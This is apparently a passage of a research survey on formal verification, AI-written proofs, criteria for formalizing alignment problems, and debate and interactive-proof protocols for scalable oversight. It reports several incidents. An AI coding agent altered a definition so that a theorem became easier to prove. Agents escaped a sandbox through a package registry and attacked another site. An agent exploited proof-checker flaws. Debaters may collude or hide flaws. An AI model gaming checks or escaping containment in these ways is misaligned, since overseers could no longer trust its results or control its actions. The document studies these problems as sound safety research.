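Proving richer properties usually requires a proof assistant. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), two of the main ones, rest on a correspondence between proofs and programs that Haskell Curry and William Howard worked out. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. So the program that takes a pair $(a, b)$ and returns $(b, a)$ is a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A". Programming languages already check types, for instance that a function meant to return a number does return one. If types can express any mathematical statement, the same kind of check decides whether a proof is valid.

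A small program called the kernel does this checking, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models, since the kernel rejects anything they hallucinate. The kernel could still contain a bug, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider whether a model has exploited one.

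### From Intel's division bug to verified kernels

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 it gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, because a lookup table had a few wrong entries. Intel put the chance of an error at one in nine billion random divisions. It takes about $3n$ random tests to have a 95% chance of catching an error that occurs once in $n$, so testers would have needed about 27 billion divisions. Intel took a $475 million charge to replace chips, then hired specialists in formal proof. About fifteen years later, its engineers relied more on proof than on testing to check the part of the Core i7 that does arithmetic. Division suited formal proof because a published standard defines the right answer as the exact quotient, rounded to a number the machine can store.

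No such standard existed for an operating system, so the seL4 team wrote their own specification. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone et al., 2009) describes a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and a proof of 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. The proof took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools that others could reuse, compared with 2.2 person-years to write the kernel itself.

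They proved refinement, which means that the specification allows everything the C code can do. For example, the specification lets the kernel run any ready program, while the C code picks one by priority. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, such as the claim that every reference the kernel might follow leads to an object of the expected type. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop and can't be subverted by malformed requests. Unlike Bentley's proof, this one uses 32-bit integers.

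For these conclusions, Klein and colleagues explicitly assumed that the compiler, assembly code, cache management and hardware were correct, and they left out 1,200 lines of start-up code. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines. Student projects and other early use had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof revealed another 144, many of them typing errors that testing had missed.

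It was risky to assume that the compiler was correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years generating random C programs, translating each with several compilers and comparing how the translated versions behaved. If two versions of a program behaved differently, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested had silently mistranslated some valid program.

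That includes CompCert, a compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues had verified in Rocq. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the proof's length as eight times that of the compiler. CompCert's mistranslations came from its front end, which the proof didn't then cover. In every other compiler, the testers also found bugs in the middle part, which rearranges programs to make them faster. They found none in CompCert's verified middle part after six years of processor time, according to a passage quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019). CompCert also sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the formal model of the processor left out the limit. Bentley made the same mistake, but here a later tool caught it.

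The seL4 team later eliminated the assumption that the compiler is correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports a proof that the kernel's binary code, the instructions the processor runs, correctly implements its C code.

A 2026 experiment found a similar pattern to the compiler tests. AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another agent ran this version more than 105 million times on hostile inputs over a weekend. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a way to crash the unverified part that reads ZIP archives. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The runtime reserved $24 + n$ bytes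 to store $n$ bytes, and when $n$ was close to $2^{64}$ this sum wrapped round to a tiny number.

### The verification of 123 libraries

Verifying one small kernel took twenty person-years, which was a strong argument against verifying ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) greatly weakens that argument. In a project with the company Theorem, Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

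The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random input and check for errors. The project restated what each test checks as a mathematical property for Claude to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks.

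The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) ("Anthropic develops a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI"). They are about 900 times as long as the original seL4 proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files.

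The guarantee holds for a model of a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with simulated Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory. It does not cover faulty hardware, interacting threads or code loaded while the program runs. RISC-V is also much less common than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, which are harder to model. On 30 October, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86. Both projects worked on binary code, so neither proof depends on a compiler being correct.

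The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look stronger than it is, because "never crashes" is a far weaker property than "does what the specification requires". A library that returned an empty answer to every request would never crash. The project could also cover so many libraries because the property is weak. Not crashing means the same thing for all of them, and the existing tests supplied the rest, so nobody had to work out what each library was for.

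Some of Claude's other proofs in the project went further. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of CPython, the usual interpreter. That proof applies to real Python only if the description is accurate, and part of the evidence for this came from testing. OpenNET reports that Claude's interpreter and CPython agreed on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and that the differences were known edge cases.

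### Who checks the specification?

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program verification would never earn the trust that mathematics does. They said that mathematicians believe a theorem because others read the proof, retell it, simplify it and use it, and that nobody would do this for a proof with thousands of tedious lines about a payroll program. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits their argument now that AI has made engineers enthusiastic about verification.

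Proof checkers have largely answered the objection for proofs, since a computer can check them however tedious they are, and AI has now reduced the work of writing them. But somebody still has to read the specification. The main theorem about the Lean version of zlib states that compressing any data below a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The agents' other theorems, about the compression format, rule this out, but a reader has to notice that they are needed.

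Keles thinks the traditional safeguards against trivial theorems are failing. People could assume that seL4's theorems weren't trivial because other researchers had reviewed them and built on them, but nobody can do this for everything that AI systems now verify. He would have people name the property that was proved instead of saying "formally verified software". *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a case where naming the property would have helped. SP1 Hypercube produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Its makers had announced a project to verify "all of the core" components, but the proofs established strong properties only for certain parts of the system.

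Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification firm, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specification and modelling. Its severity depends on the software. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a clear job, and a user interface to the car's seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. There seems to be no formula for an AI assistant's answers either, although people have proved narrower properties of small neural networks.

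Klein and colleagues concede that their proof doesn't guarantee that the specification describes what users expect, so they kept the specification short and abstract enough to reason about. An expert can read its 4,900 lines and compare them with what a kernel should do. Nobody has yet written a comparable specification for an AI system that answers any question a user might ask.

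## Five questions for judging whether an alignment problem is ready for a theorem

Cryptographers and program verifiers needed an agreed definition or specification before they could prove anything useful. Most alignment problems don't have one yet, so someone deciding which to work on or fund needs a way to tell how close each is to having one. The five questions below are this report's own test, based on those two precedents, and not an established standard.

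1. Is there a definition that people who disagree about the problem would accept?
2. Does the object in the theorem match what developers build, or could they build systems to match it?
3. Can anyone check the assumptions on a real system?
4. Does the conclusion survive small errors in the assumptions?
5. Would anyone train, test or deploy a system differently because of the result?

### How a problem fails

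Goldwasser and Micali's game worked as a definition because a system's designer and a critic trying to break the system could both play by its rules. One way to test a definition of "safe" is to ask a critic for a system that meets it but that everyone would call dangerous. If the critic finds one easily, the definition isn't ready. Another bad sign is a definition that changes whenever a proof gets stuck. AI agents can make such changes without anyone noticing. In the Manifund grant proposal *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a mathematician reports seeing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. The mathematician plans to write the definitions and statements by hand, let AI write the proofs, and use a separate program to check that the statements haven't changed.

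A mismatch between the theorem and the real system is often discovered only after an accident. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) discusses the sandbox, or isolated test environment, from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A sandbox blocks forbidden actions only on the routes it monitors, and the agents left through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. A theorem about a fully enclosed sandbox would have been true but useless here. Sometimes developers can change the system to suit the theorem, as cryptographers do. Kang and Kim recommend designing any system that contains an AI agent so that a proof of its safety exists before deployment. Nobody knows how to do this for a large language model, but it is more realistic for the sandbox around one.

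Some assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, are uncertain, but anyone can try to disprove them. The assumption that a model behaves the same in use as in tests is much harder to check. A theorem does poorly on this question if its proponents can't describe any way to measure the quantity they assume to be small.

Kang and Kim list four assumptions behind a proof of safety: the proof checker accepts only valid proofs, the underlying theory is consistent, the definitions express what people mean by safety, and the model matches the deployed system. The first assumption recently failed for the proof checker Lean. OpenAI reported three flaws after adversarial testing with AI, and an OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a contradiction in two different ways. Lean 4.34.0 fixed all three flaws.

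Assumptions about real systems are rarely exactly true, so it matters what happens when they are slightly false. Take the earlier bound for a network that passes 10,000 tests, which puts its failure rate at no more than 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Suppose that the inputs in real use come from a slightly different distribution, so that the probability of any event can differ by up to $\varepsilon$ from its value in testing. The failure rate in use is then at most

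$$0.03\% + \varepsilon.$$

This bound weakens gradually, though an $\varepsilon$ of 1% is already much larger than the original figure. Other conclusions fail completely. If each step of a task fails with probability at most 0.1%, we can conclude only that the probability of some failure in 1,000 steps is at most 1000 × 0.1% = 100%, which guarantees nothing. Similarly, an agent that searches for exits can escape a sandbox that guards 99 of its 100 exits by finding the unguarded one.

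The simplest way to check whether a result would change what anyone does is to imagine that the theorem is false and ask who would act differently. A refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would be a major result, but it might have no practical effect. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute tries to secure a use in advance. It sketches safety cases, structured arguments that a particular system is safe, and looks for gaps. It expects that many of these gaps can become well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science. Anyone who solves one of these problems will already know which safety case the solution is for.

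### The inequality tool, from definition to use

Levine follows a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities through five stages, showing how these failures can arise even in mathematics, which has the best definitions of any field.

The developers first specify that the prover must return a checkable proof or answer "unknown". They measure success as the share of benchmark inequalities it proves within fixed limits on time and proof length. They train it on worked proofs and test it on inequalities they held back. Mathematicians then use it to prove lemmas in their own work.

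Levine doesn't give a particular inequality, but a standard exercise will do. For positive numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ that add up to 1, show that $3(ab+bc+ca) \le 1$. The proof is a sum of squares, one of the patterns in the tool's training data:

$$(a+b+c)^2 - 3(ab+bc+ca) = \tfrac12\left[(a-b)^2 + (b-c)^2 + (c-a)^2\right].$$

The right side can't be negative, and $(a+b+c)^2$ is 1.

Suppose the tool has to translate the user's request into Lean. Lean treats a number as a whole number unless something indicates otherwise. If the tool leaves that default in place, its hypotheses describe three positive whole numbers that add up to 1. No such numbers exist, so the claim is true because there are no cases to check, and Lean accepts a very short proof. The proof is correct, and the statement follows from the one the user wanted, but the result is worthless.

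Levine traces this kind of failure to the definition stage, because the developers asked for a proof and never said that the statement had to be the intended one. Other complaints come from other stages. If the tool has a high pass rate but can't prove the one hard lemma a user needs, the developers measured the wrong thing, because the benchmark contained too many short template problems. If the tool mishandles zero denominators, its training data contained too few of them. For example, $1/a + 1/b + 1/c \ge 9$ holds for the same positive $a$, $b$, $c$. But Lean counts $1/0$ as 0, so if the user carelessly allows zeros, $a = 0$, $b = c = \frac12$ gives only 4. The tool should then answer "unknown".

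The tool does well on definition, since mathematicians agree about what a formal proof is. It is weak on matching the formal statement to the user's intention, and it can't tolerate even small errors there, because a theorem about whole numbers may not apply to fractions. The user can check the match, though. Asking for one example of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that satisfies the hypotheses would expose the mistake immediately, and the Manifund applicant plans to include such checks with every formal definition. Research mathematics needs the same care. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that a model settled nine open conjectures with Lean proofs, and gives the same warning about their formal statements.

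All of this depends on the user knowing what they meant. Someone who asks for a proof that a model "will accept correction" may not have decided what would count as accepting it.

### Two hundred pages of problems in one night

Levine's survey draws its open problems from the Math for AI Safety (MAIS) repository, a public collection that began in July 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems in one night while Levine slept. Levine then had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check whether each problem was open, well posed, and plausibly relevant to AI safety. The repository's master list started with the problems that passed. During the audit, Sol also found a gap in a published proof, which its author then corrected.

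The audit was a sensible filter, but weaker than the five questions. A problem can be well posed even if it relies on a definition of "goal" that many researchers reject, and it can be plausibly relevant even if no decision depends on the answer. Levine doesn't list checkable assumptions or tolerance of errors among the audit's criteria, although some of the problems involve finding versions of known theorems that allow for noisy data.

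For solutions, Levine points to the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which Mario Brčić maintains. It collects Lean proofs of results relevant to AI safety and includes verdicts on submitted solutions to MAIS problems. A verdict can establish that a solution is correct, but not that the problem was worth solving, and that second judgement is harder to keep up with when an AI can write 200 pages overnight.

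### A forecast about asking questions

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, written by an undergraduate in late 2024, predicted that posing questions would soon replace solving them as the bottleneck in theoretical alignment. OpenAI had just announced o3, which scored much higher than earlier models on a hard mathematics benchmark, and the essay forecast near-superhuman proofs in Lean within months. It therefore gave alignment theorists two or three months to agree on formal definitions and prepare banks of 100 to 1,000 questions each. It also insisted on formal proofs, because models tended to hide the flaws in informal ones.

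The timing was wrong, since OpenAI's mass release of proofs came almost two years later. The author also expected a period when AI could solve hard problems but was still poor at long projects. Instead, the two abilities arrived close together, and by July 2026 Claude could work on the HAWK attack for 60 hours.

But the main prediction has held up well. A few weeks after posting it, the author reported that no question bank existed because "the language to ask the questions doesn't exist yet". Lean users hadn't formalized most of the necessary objects, including Nash equilibria and computational complexity. The author started a project to formalize them, but it soon grew too large for one student. Ordinary mathematics, where most of the definitions already existed, got its question bank sooner. *Scaling the Mathematics Open Problem Benchmark* describes a public collection of open problems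 in Lean that Google DeepMind launched in 2025, partly to clarify what the conjectures mean.

A result from November 2026 addressed a precise question that Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who works on mathematical theories of learning, had already posed. She had compared two ways of describing a long word compactly. One builds the word by interleaving shorter pieces, as "ace" and "bdf" make "abcdef". The other copies evenly spaced letters from earlier in the word to evenly spaced positions later on. Kosoy proved that for a word of length $n$, the copying description is at most about $n^{1/3}$ times as large as the interleaving one, and asked whether this factor was the best possible.

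In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, Mayer (2026) answers that the right exponent is 1/4. For a word of a trillion letters, this lowers the factor from about 10,000 to at most about 2,000. AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI found the constructions and proofs, wrote the Lean version and reviewed one another's work. Mayer asked for a better exponent and simpler proofs, chose among the results, and checked that the main Lean statements matched the text. Three of the four full audits of the paper turned up errors, so human and AI review still mattered.

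Kosoy has a reasonably fast method for predicting the next letter of a word, and it makes few mistakes when the copying description is small. If the two descriptions were always nearly the same size, the method would also work well for every word with a small interleaving description. Mayer's result shows that they aren't, so that argument fails, though another method might still succeed. This changes what a theorist would try next, but for now it doesn't change how a company would train a language model. AI overcame the difficulty of the proof, but the theorem is still as far from real networks as the original question was.

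The Manifund applicant similarly concludes that theoretical AI safety as a whole is held up more by a lack of good definitions and conjectures than by a lack of proofs, and that it has no good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system.

### When an experiment would answer sooner

Some alignment problems don't need a theorem yet, because trying things out works faster. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of AI agents that looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small language model for about 30 minutes, and built on the methods that scored best.

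The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}},$$

so raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5. The agents tried to increase the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. Under this rule, scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 give a total of 0, so a method had to improve everything. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability didn't count.

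For all ten failures, the top method also improved behaviour on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Still, someone who wants a model to flatter users less should probably run this kind of search before looking for a theorem about flattery.

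The benchmarks are themselves definitions, and they can be too narrow. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out problems such as scalable oversight, where no benchmark can show whether a fix works and people may miss the errors. A theorem could add more on those problems.

Experiments also can't establish that something never happens. Kang and Kim explain this with the logical distinction between claims that something exists and claims about every case. One working attack proves that a program has a security hole, but failed attacks can't prove that it has none unless they are known to cover every possible input. They also prove that choosing attacks more cleverly doesn't remove the difficulty. Any automatic procedure that declares a program safe after a limited number of failed attacks will wrongly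 clear infinitely many unsafe programs. If it wrongly cleared only finitely many, adding those as exceptions would give a perfect test for safety, which Turing's theorem rules out.

Strictly, the argument applies to machines with unlimited memory. A real machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so one could check them all in principle, but not in practice when $n$ is in the billions. A particular program may still be provably safe. An experiment is the better choice when people can recognise the failure and tolerate missing it occasionally, but a claim that must hold against a determined attacker eventually needs a proof.

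### The objection that definitions come last

A test that starts by asking for a definition may exclude the problems that matter most. People tend to work on what they can already state, and the hardest parts of alignment may resist definition because nobody yet knows what goals or understanding are. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* offers some evidence of this bias. It tried to include work at an early, hard-to-describe stage, but admits that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". Levine deliberately chose the dry terms "legible", "steerable" and "cooperative" because mathematicians might be able to define and measure them, and concedes that many safety researchers think they leave out something essential.

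History also supports the objection. Secrecy had no agreed definition until 1982, so a strict funder using these questions in 1977 might have turned down RSA. Mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before they had a precise definition of a limit. A premature definition can also do damage if developers train on it, as happens when they train a content recommender using time on the platform as the measure of benefit to the user.

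These examples show that a problem can be important long before it is ready for a theorem. If people can't agree on a definition, the next step is to look for one, and a funder who used the five questions only to reject proposals would neglect that work. The search for a definition should be judged by a different standard from proving theorems. Goldwasser and Micali's first definition was too weak, but it was precise enough for others to see what it left out. A tentative definition of corrigibility could be worth funding for the same reason, even if critics find a serious flaw in it within a month. It is harder to justify years of support for a programme that never proposes a definition precise enough for critics to show that it is wrong.

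## Checking the work of a stronger AI: interactive proofs and debate

A lawyer who has to read every clause of a contract gains little from having an AI write it. Scalable oversight needs ways to check an AI's work with far less effort than doing the work would take, even when the AI may be trying to mislead the judge. Complexity theorists have studied a version of this problem since 1985, so this part of alignment began with good definitions.

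### Proofs by conversation

An interactive proof has a powerful but untrusted prover and a weak verifier who can toss coins and ask questions. The prover makes a claim, the two exchange messages, and the verifier accepts or rejects. The protocol is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim. It is sound if no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim with more than a small probability.

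Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look the same to her, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

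Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. A verifier who reads a written proof on her own can settle the problems in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have short, checkable proofs. In 1990 Adi Shamir showed that she can settle every problem in the class PSPACE by questioning a prover, a result written as IP = PSPACE. A computer can solve PSPACE problems with a modest amount of memory, though it may need an astronomical amount of time. An example is working out which player can force a win in a complicated board game with a limit on the number of moves.

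Shamir built on a method for counting. Of the four ways to make $x$ and $y$ true or false, how many make "$x$ or $y$" true? The prover claims three. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "$x$ or $y$" with the polynomial

$$g(x,y) = x + y - xy,$$

which is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. The prover is now claiming that the four values of $g$ add up to 3. Both parties work with remainders mod 101.

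The prover adds $g(x,0)$ and $g(x,1)$ and sends the result, $x+1$. The verifier checks that the values of $x+1$ at $x=0$ and $x=1$ add up to 3. She then picks a random number for $x$, say 7, where $x+1$ is 8, and asks the prover to justify the 8. He sends $g(7,y) = 7-6y$, and she checks that its values at $y=0$ and $y=1$ add up to 8. She picks a random number for $y$, say 5, where $7-6y$ is −23. Finally, she works out $g(7,5)$ herself, gets −23, and accepts.

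A prover who claimed four would have to send a line other than $x+1$. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the verifier's random choice of $x$ almost always leaves him with another false claim, which she catches when she computes $g$ herself. A formula with 100 variables has $2^{100}$ settings, but the conversation takes only 100 rounds.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AIs to win debates against each other. The AIs take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

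Debate helps a weak judge by narrowing a long computation down to one step that the judge can check. Take a computation with a billion steps, which Alice says ends in "yes" and Bob says ends in "no". Alice writes down the contents of the computer's memory at the halfway point. If her answer is wrong, at least one of the two halves, as she describes it, contains an error. Bob picks that half, and Alice writes down the memory at its midpoint. After 30 rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks it. This works for any computation whose memory is small enough to write down, so debate also covers all of PSPACE.

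*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how debate might look in practice. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another says that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces through the function, and the second objects to one call to a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which a person can look up without understanding the program.

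In the 2018 experiment, the judge was a small network that received only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When two agents that had access to the whole digit argued for different answers by choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the judge needs to read only a very small part of a debate's transcript.

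All this depends on one debater being truthful and able to find the error. If Bob picks the half without the error, because he is mistaken or working with Alice, the debate ends on a correct step and the judge approves a false answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find this assumption especially worrying. The assumption amounts to hoping that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may hold in some subjects but not others.

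### Human judgment as an oracle

Shamir's theorem covers the same problems as debate with only one prover, whom the verifier doesn't have to trust, but his method requires the verifier to know the formula being checked. Debate is still useful when the verifier doesn't know the formula, as when the claim is about a person's judgment. Suppose the prover claims that a lawyer would approve three of four clauses, numbered (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). To finish Shamir's protocol, the verifier might have to ask the lawyer about clause (7,5), which doesn't exist.

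In the theory, the lawyer is an oracle, a source of answers that a computation can query without seeing how the answers are produced. A database or a laboratory test can also be an oracle. A theorem relativizes if it stays true no matter which oracle the parties can query. Chen and colleagues report that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) think a theorem about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because nobody can write human judgment down as a formula. This rule of thumb matters less when a program can do the checking.

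IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize, meaning that it can fail when all parties are given access to the same oracle. It is false relative to a random oracle, for example. The halving argument for debate does relativize, because it narrows the dispute to a single step without using any facts about how steps are computed. If the oracle is a lawyer and the last disputed step is a question to the lawyer, the judge can ask the lawyer that question.

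In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no protocol with a single prover can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. Suppose the oracle is a human who answers a million yes-or-no questions, and the output is whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Changing any one answer changes the output, so a verifier without an honest debater to point out the error has to check all million answers. An efficient protocol without the second debater therefore has to restrict the computation or add some other assumption.

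### When neither debater can find the flaw

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2024) gives a version for debaters that run in polynomial time, in which the judge needs only a constant number of human answers, however long the computation is. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument for their answer in a form that people could check. For the change to a program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. The original debate avoided this because the debaters expanded only the disputed parts.

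Expanding only the disputed parts leads to another problem, which the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose Alice claims that 3233, the number from the RSA example, is prime. Bob knows this is false, because $2^{3232}$ leaves remainder 1581 on division by 3233, and by Euler's theorem the remainder would be 1 if 3233 were prime. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to 56 into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of 3233. Only her claim about the range containing 53 is false, and Bob can find it because the number is small. With a 600-digit number, he could still tell that Alice is wrong, but he would have to factor the number to find the false claim. Alice may not know which claim is false either. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it also appeared in Barnes's experiments with human debaters.

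In prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, now the estimator, only has to give a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from that subclaim until a human settles the final claim. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice most likely picks a true one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains little. To gain more, she would have to know which subclaim is false.

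Bob could abuse this by doubting many true subclaims a little. The protocol therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr[\text{the overall answer changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon .$$

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning the majority requires flipping a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If someone flips a random quarter of the supporting studies, each supporting study changes with probability 1/4 and the result always changes, so $\rho = 4$. For a proof with 1,000 steps that all have to be right, $\rho = 1000$.

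If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. This is the safer choice, because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments. A bigger difficulty is the computation Bob's strategy requires, which grows in proportion to $q \cdot 2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per step. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 32,768 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, and Bob's strategy depends on Alice's.

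The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, now co-authors, found and fixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the first version defined stability using conditional probabilities, whereas the corrected definition uses the separate probability of each subclaim. In the corrected paper, dated July 2026, they still say they believe an average-case guarantee is the best one can hope for.

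By October the same three and Brown-Cohen had a worst-case guarantee. In the protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or picks one of her subclaims at random to debate further. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a subject support her claim, when in fact no more than half do. She must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob picks one of her supposed supporters, he catches a lie with probability at least

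$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac14 .$$

If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single lie could give her the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to find it. He can reject such an argument as fragile. With three levels of subclaims, 99 papers at each step and $\rho = 4$, the bottom level has 970,299 claims. Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/64 per debate, so about 300 debates expose Alice with 99% probability.

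Honesty is now each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol for the same problem can do much better if it treats human judgment as an oracle, so a much better protocol will have to assume something about how people judge.

### One prover and a few spot checks

Chen and colleagues return to a single prover and restrict the computation instead. They call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if changing up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers never changes the output. To make a robust computation give a false output, a prover has to lie about more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers, so random checks will probably find a lie.

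The prover first lists every query the computation makes to the oracle, with the answers, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which stops him from altering it later. He then proves that running the computation with these answers gives the output he claims. Standard methods work for this step because the answers are already in the list, so no oracle is needed. Finally, the verifier picks entries at random, the prover reveals them, and she checks the answers by sending the same queries to the oracle.

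Suppose a false output needs more than 1% of the answers to be wrong. By the same reasoning as for a network that passes all its tests, 110 independent checks all miss with probability below

$$0.99^{110} \approx 0.331 < \tfrac13 .$$

With 1,375 checks, the probability falls below one in a million. These numbers are the same whether the computation involves ten thousand questions or ten million.

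Chen and colleagues have a second method for databases that doesn't need robustness. Anyone can extend a database to a polynomial, as the counting protocol did with "$x$ or $y$", and the verifier then needs only one query, at a random point. The method doesn't apply to a person's judgment, which has no such extension.

They argue that tasks involving human judgment ought to be robust anyway. People make mistakes, so an output that depends on a few of their answers doesn't mean much. If a task isn't robust, developers could rephrase each question or ask several people and take the majority answer.

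This argument works well for accidental mistakes but is weaker against a prover who chooses where to lie. The paper's opening example is a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If the contract has 10,000 clauses and one is harmful, a single false answer changes the verdict, and random checks will probably miss it. Asking three people about each clause helps very little, because the prover then needs only two false answers out of 30,000, both about the harmful clause. The verifier would need redundancy that spreads one error over the whole record. The PCP theorem, a result from the early 1990s, provides this for ordinary computations, but *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* states that it also fails when the computation uses an oracle.

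### Rewinding the prover

An AI differs from other untrusted provers in that whoever runs it can save its state and restore it later. Guan and colleagues use this to replace the cryptographic fingerprint. The prover computes its list of answers without sending it, and the verifier saves a snapshot. She asks for one entry, restores the snapshot and asks for another. The prover doesn't remember the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit. This fails if the AI can keep notes anywhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

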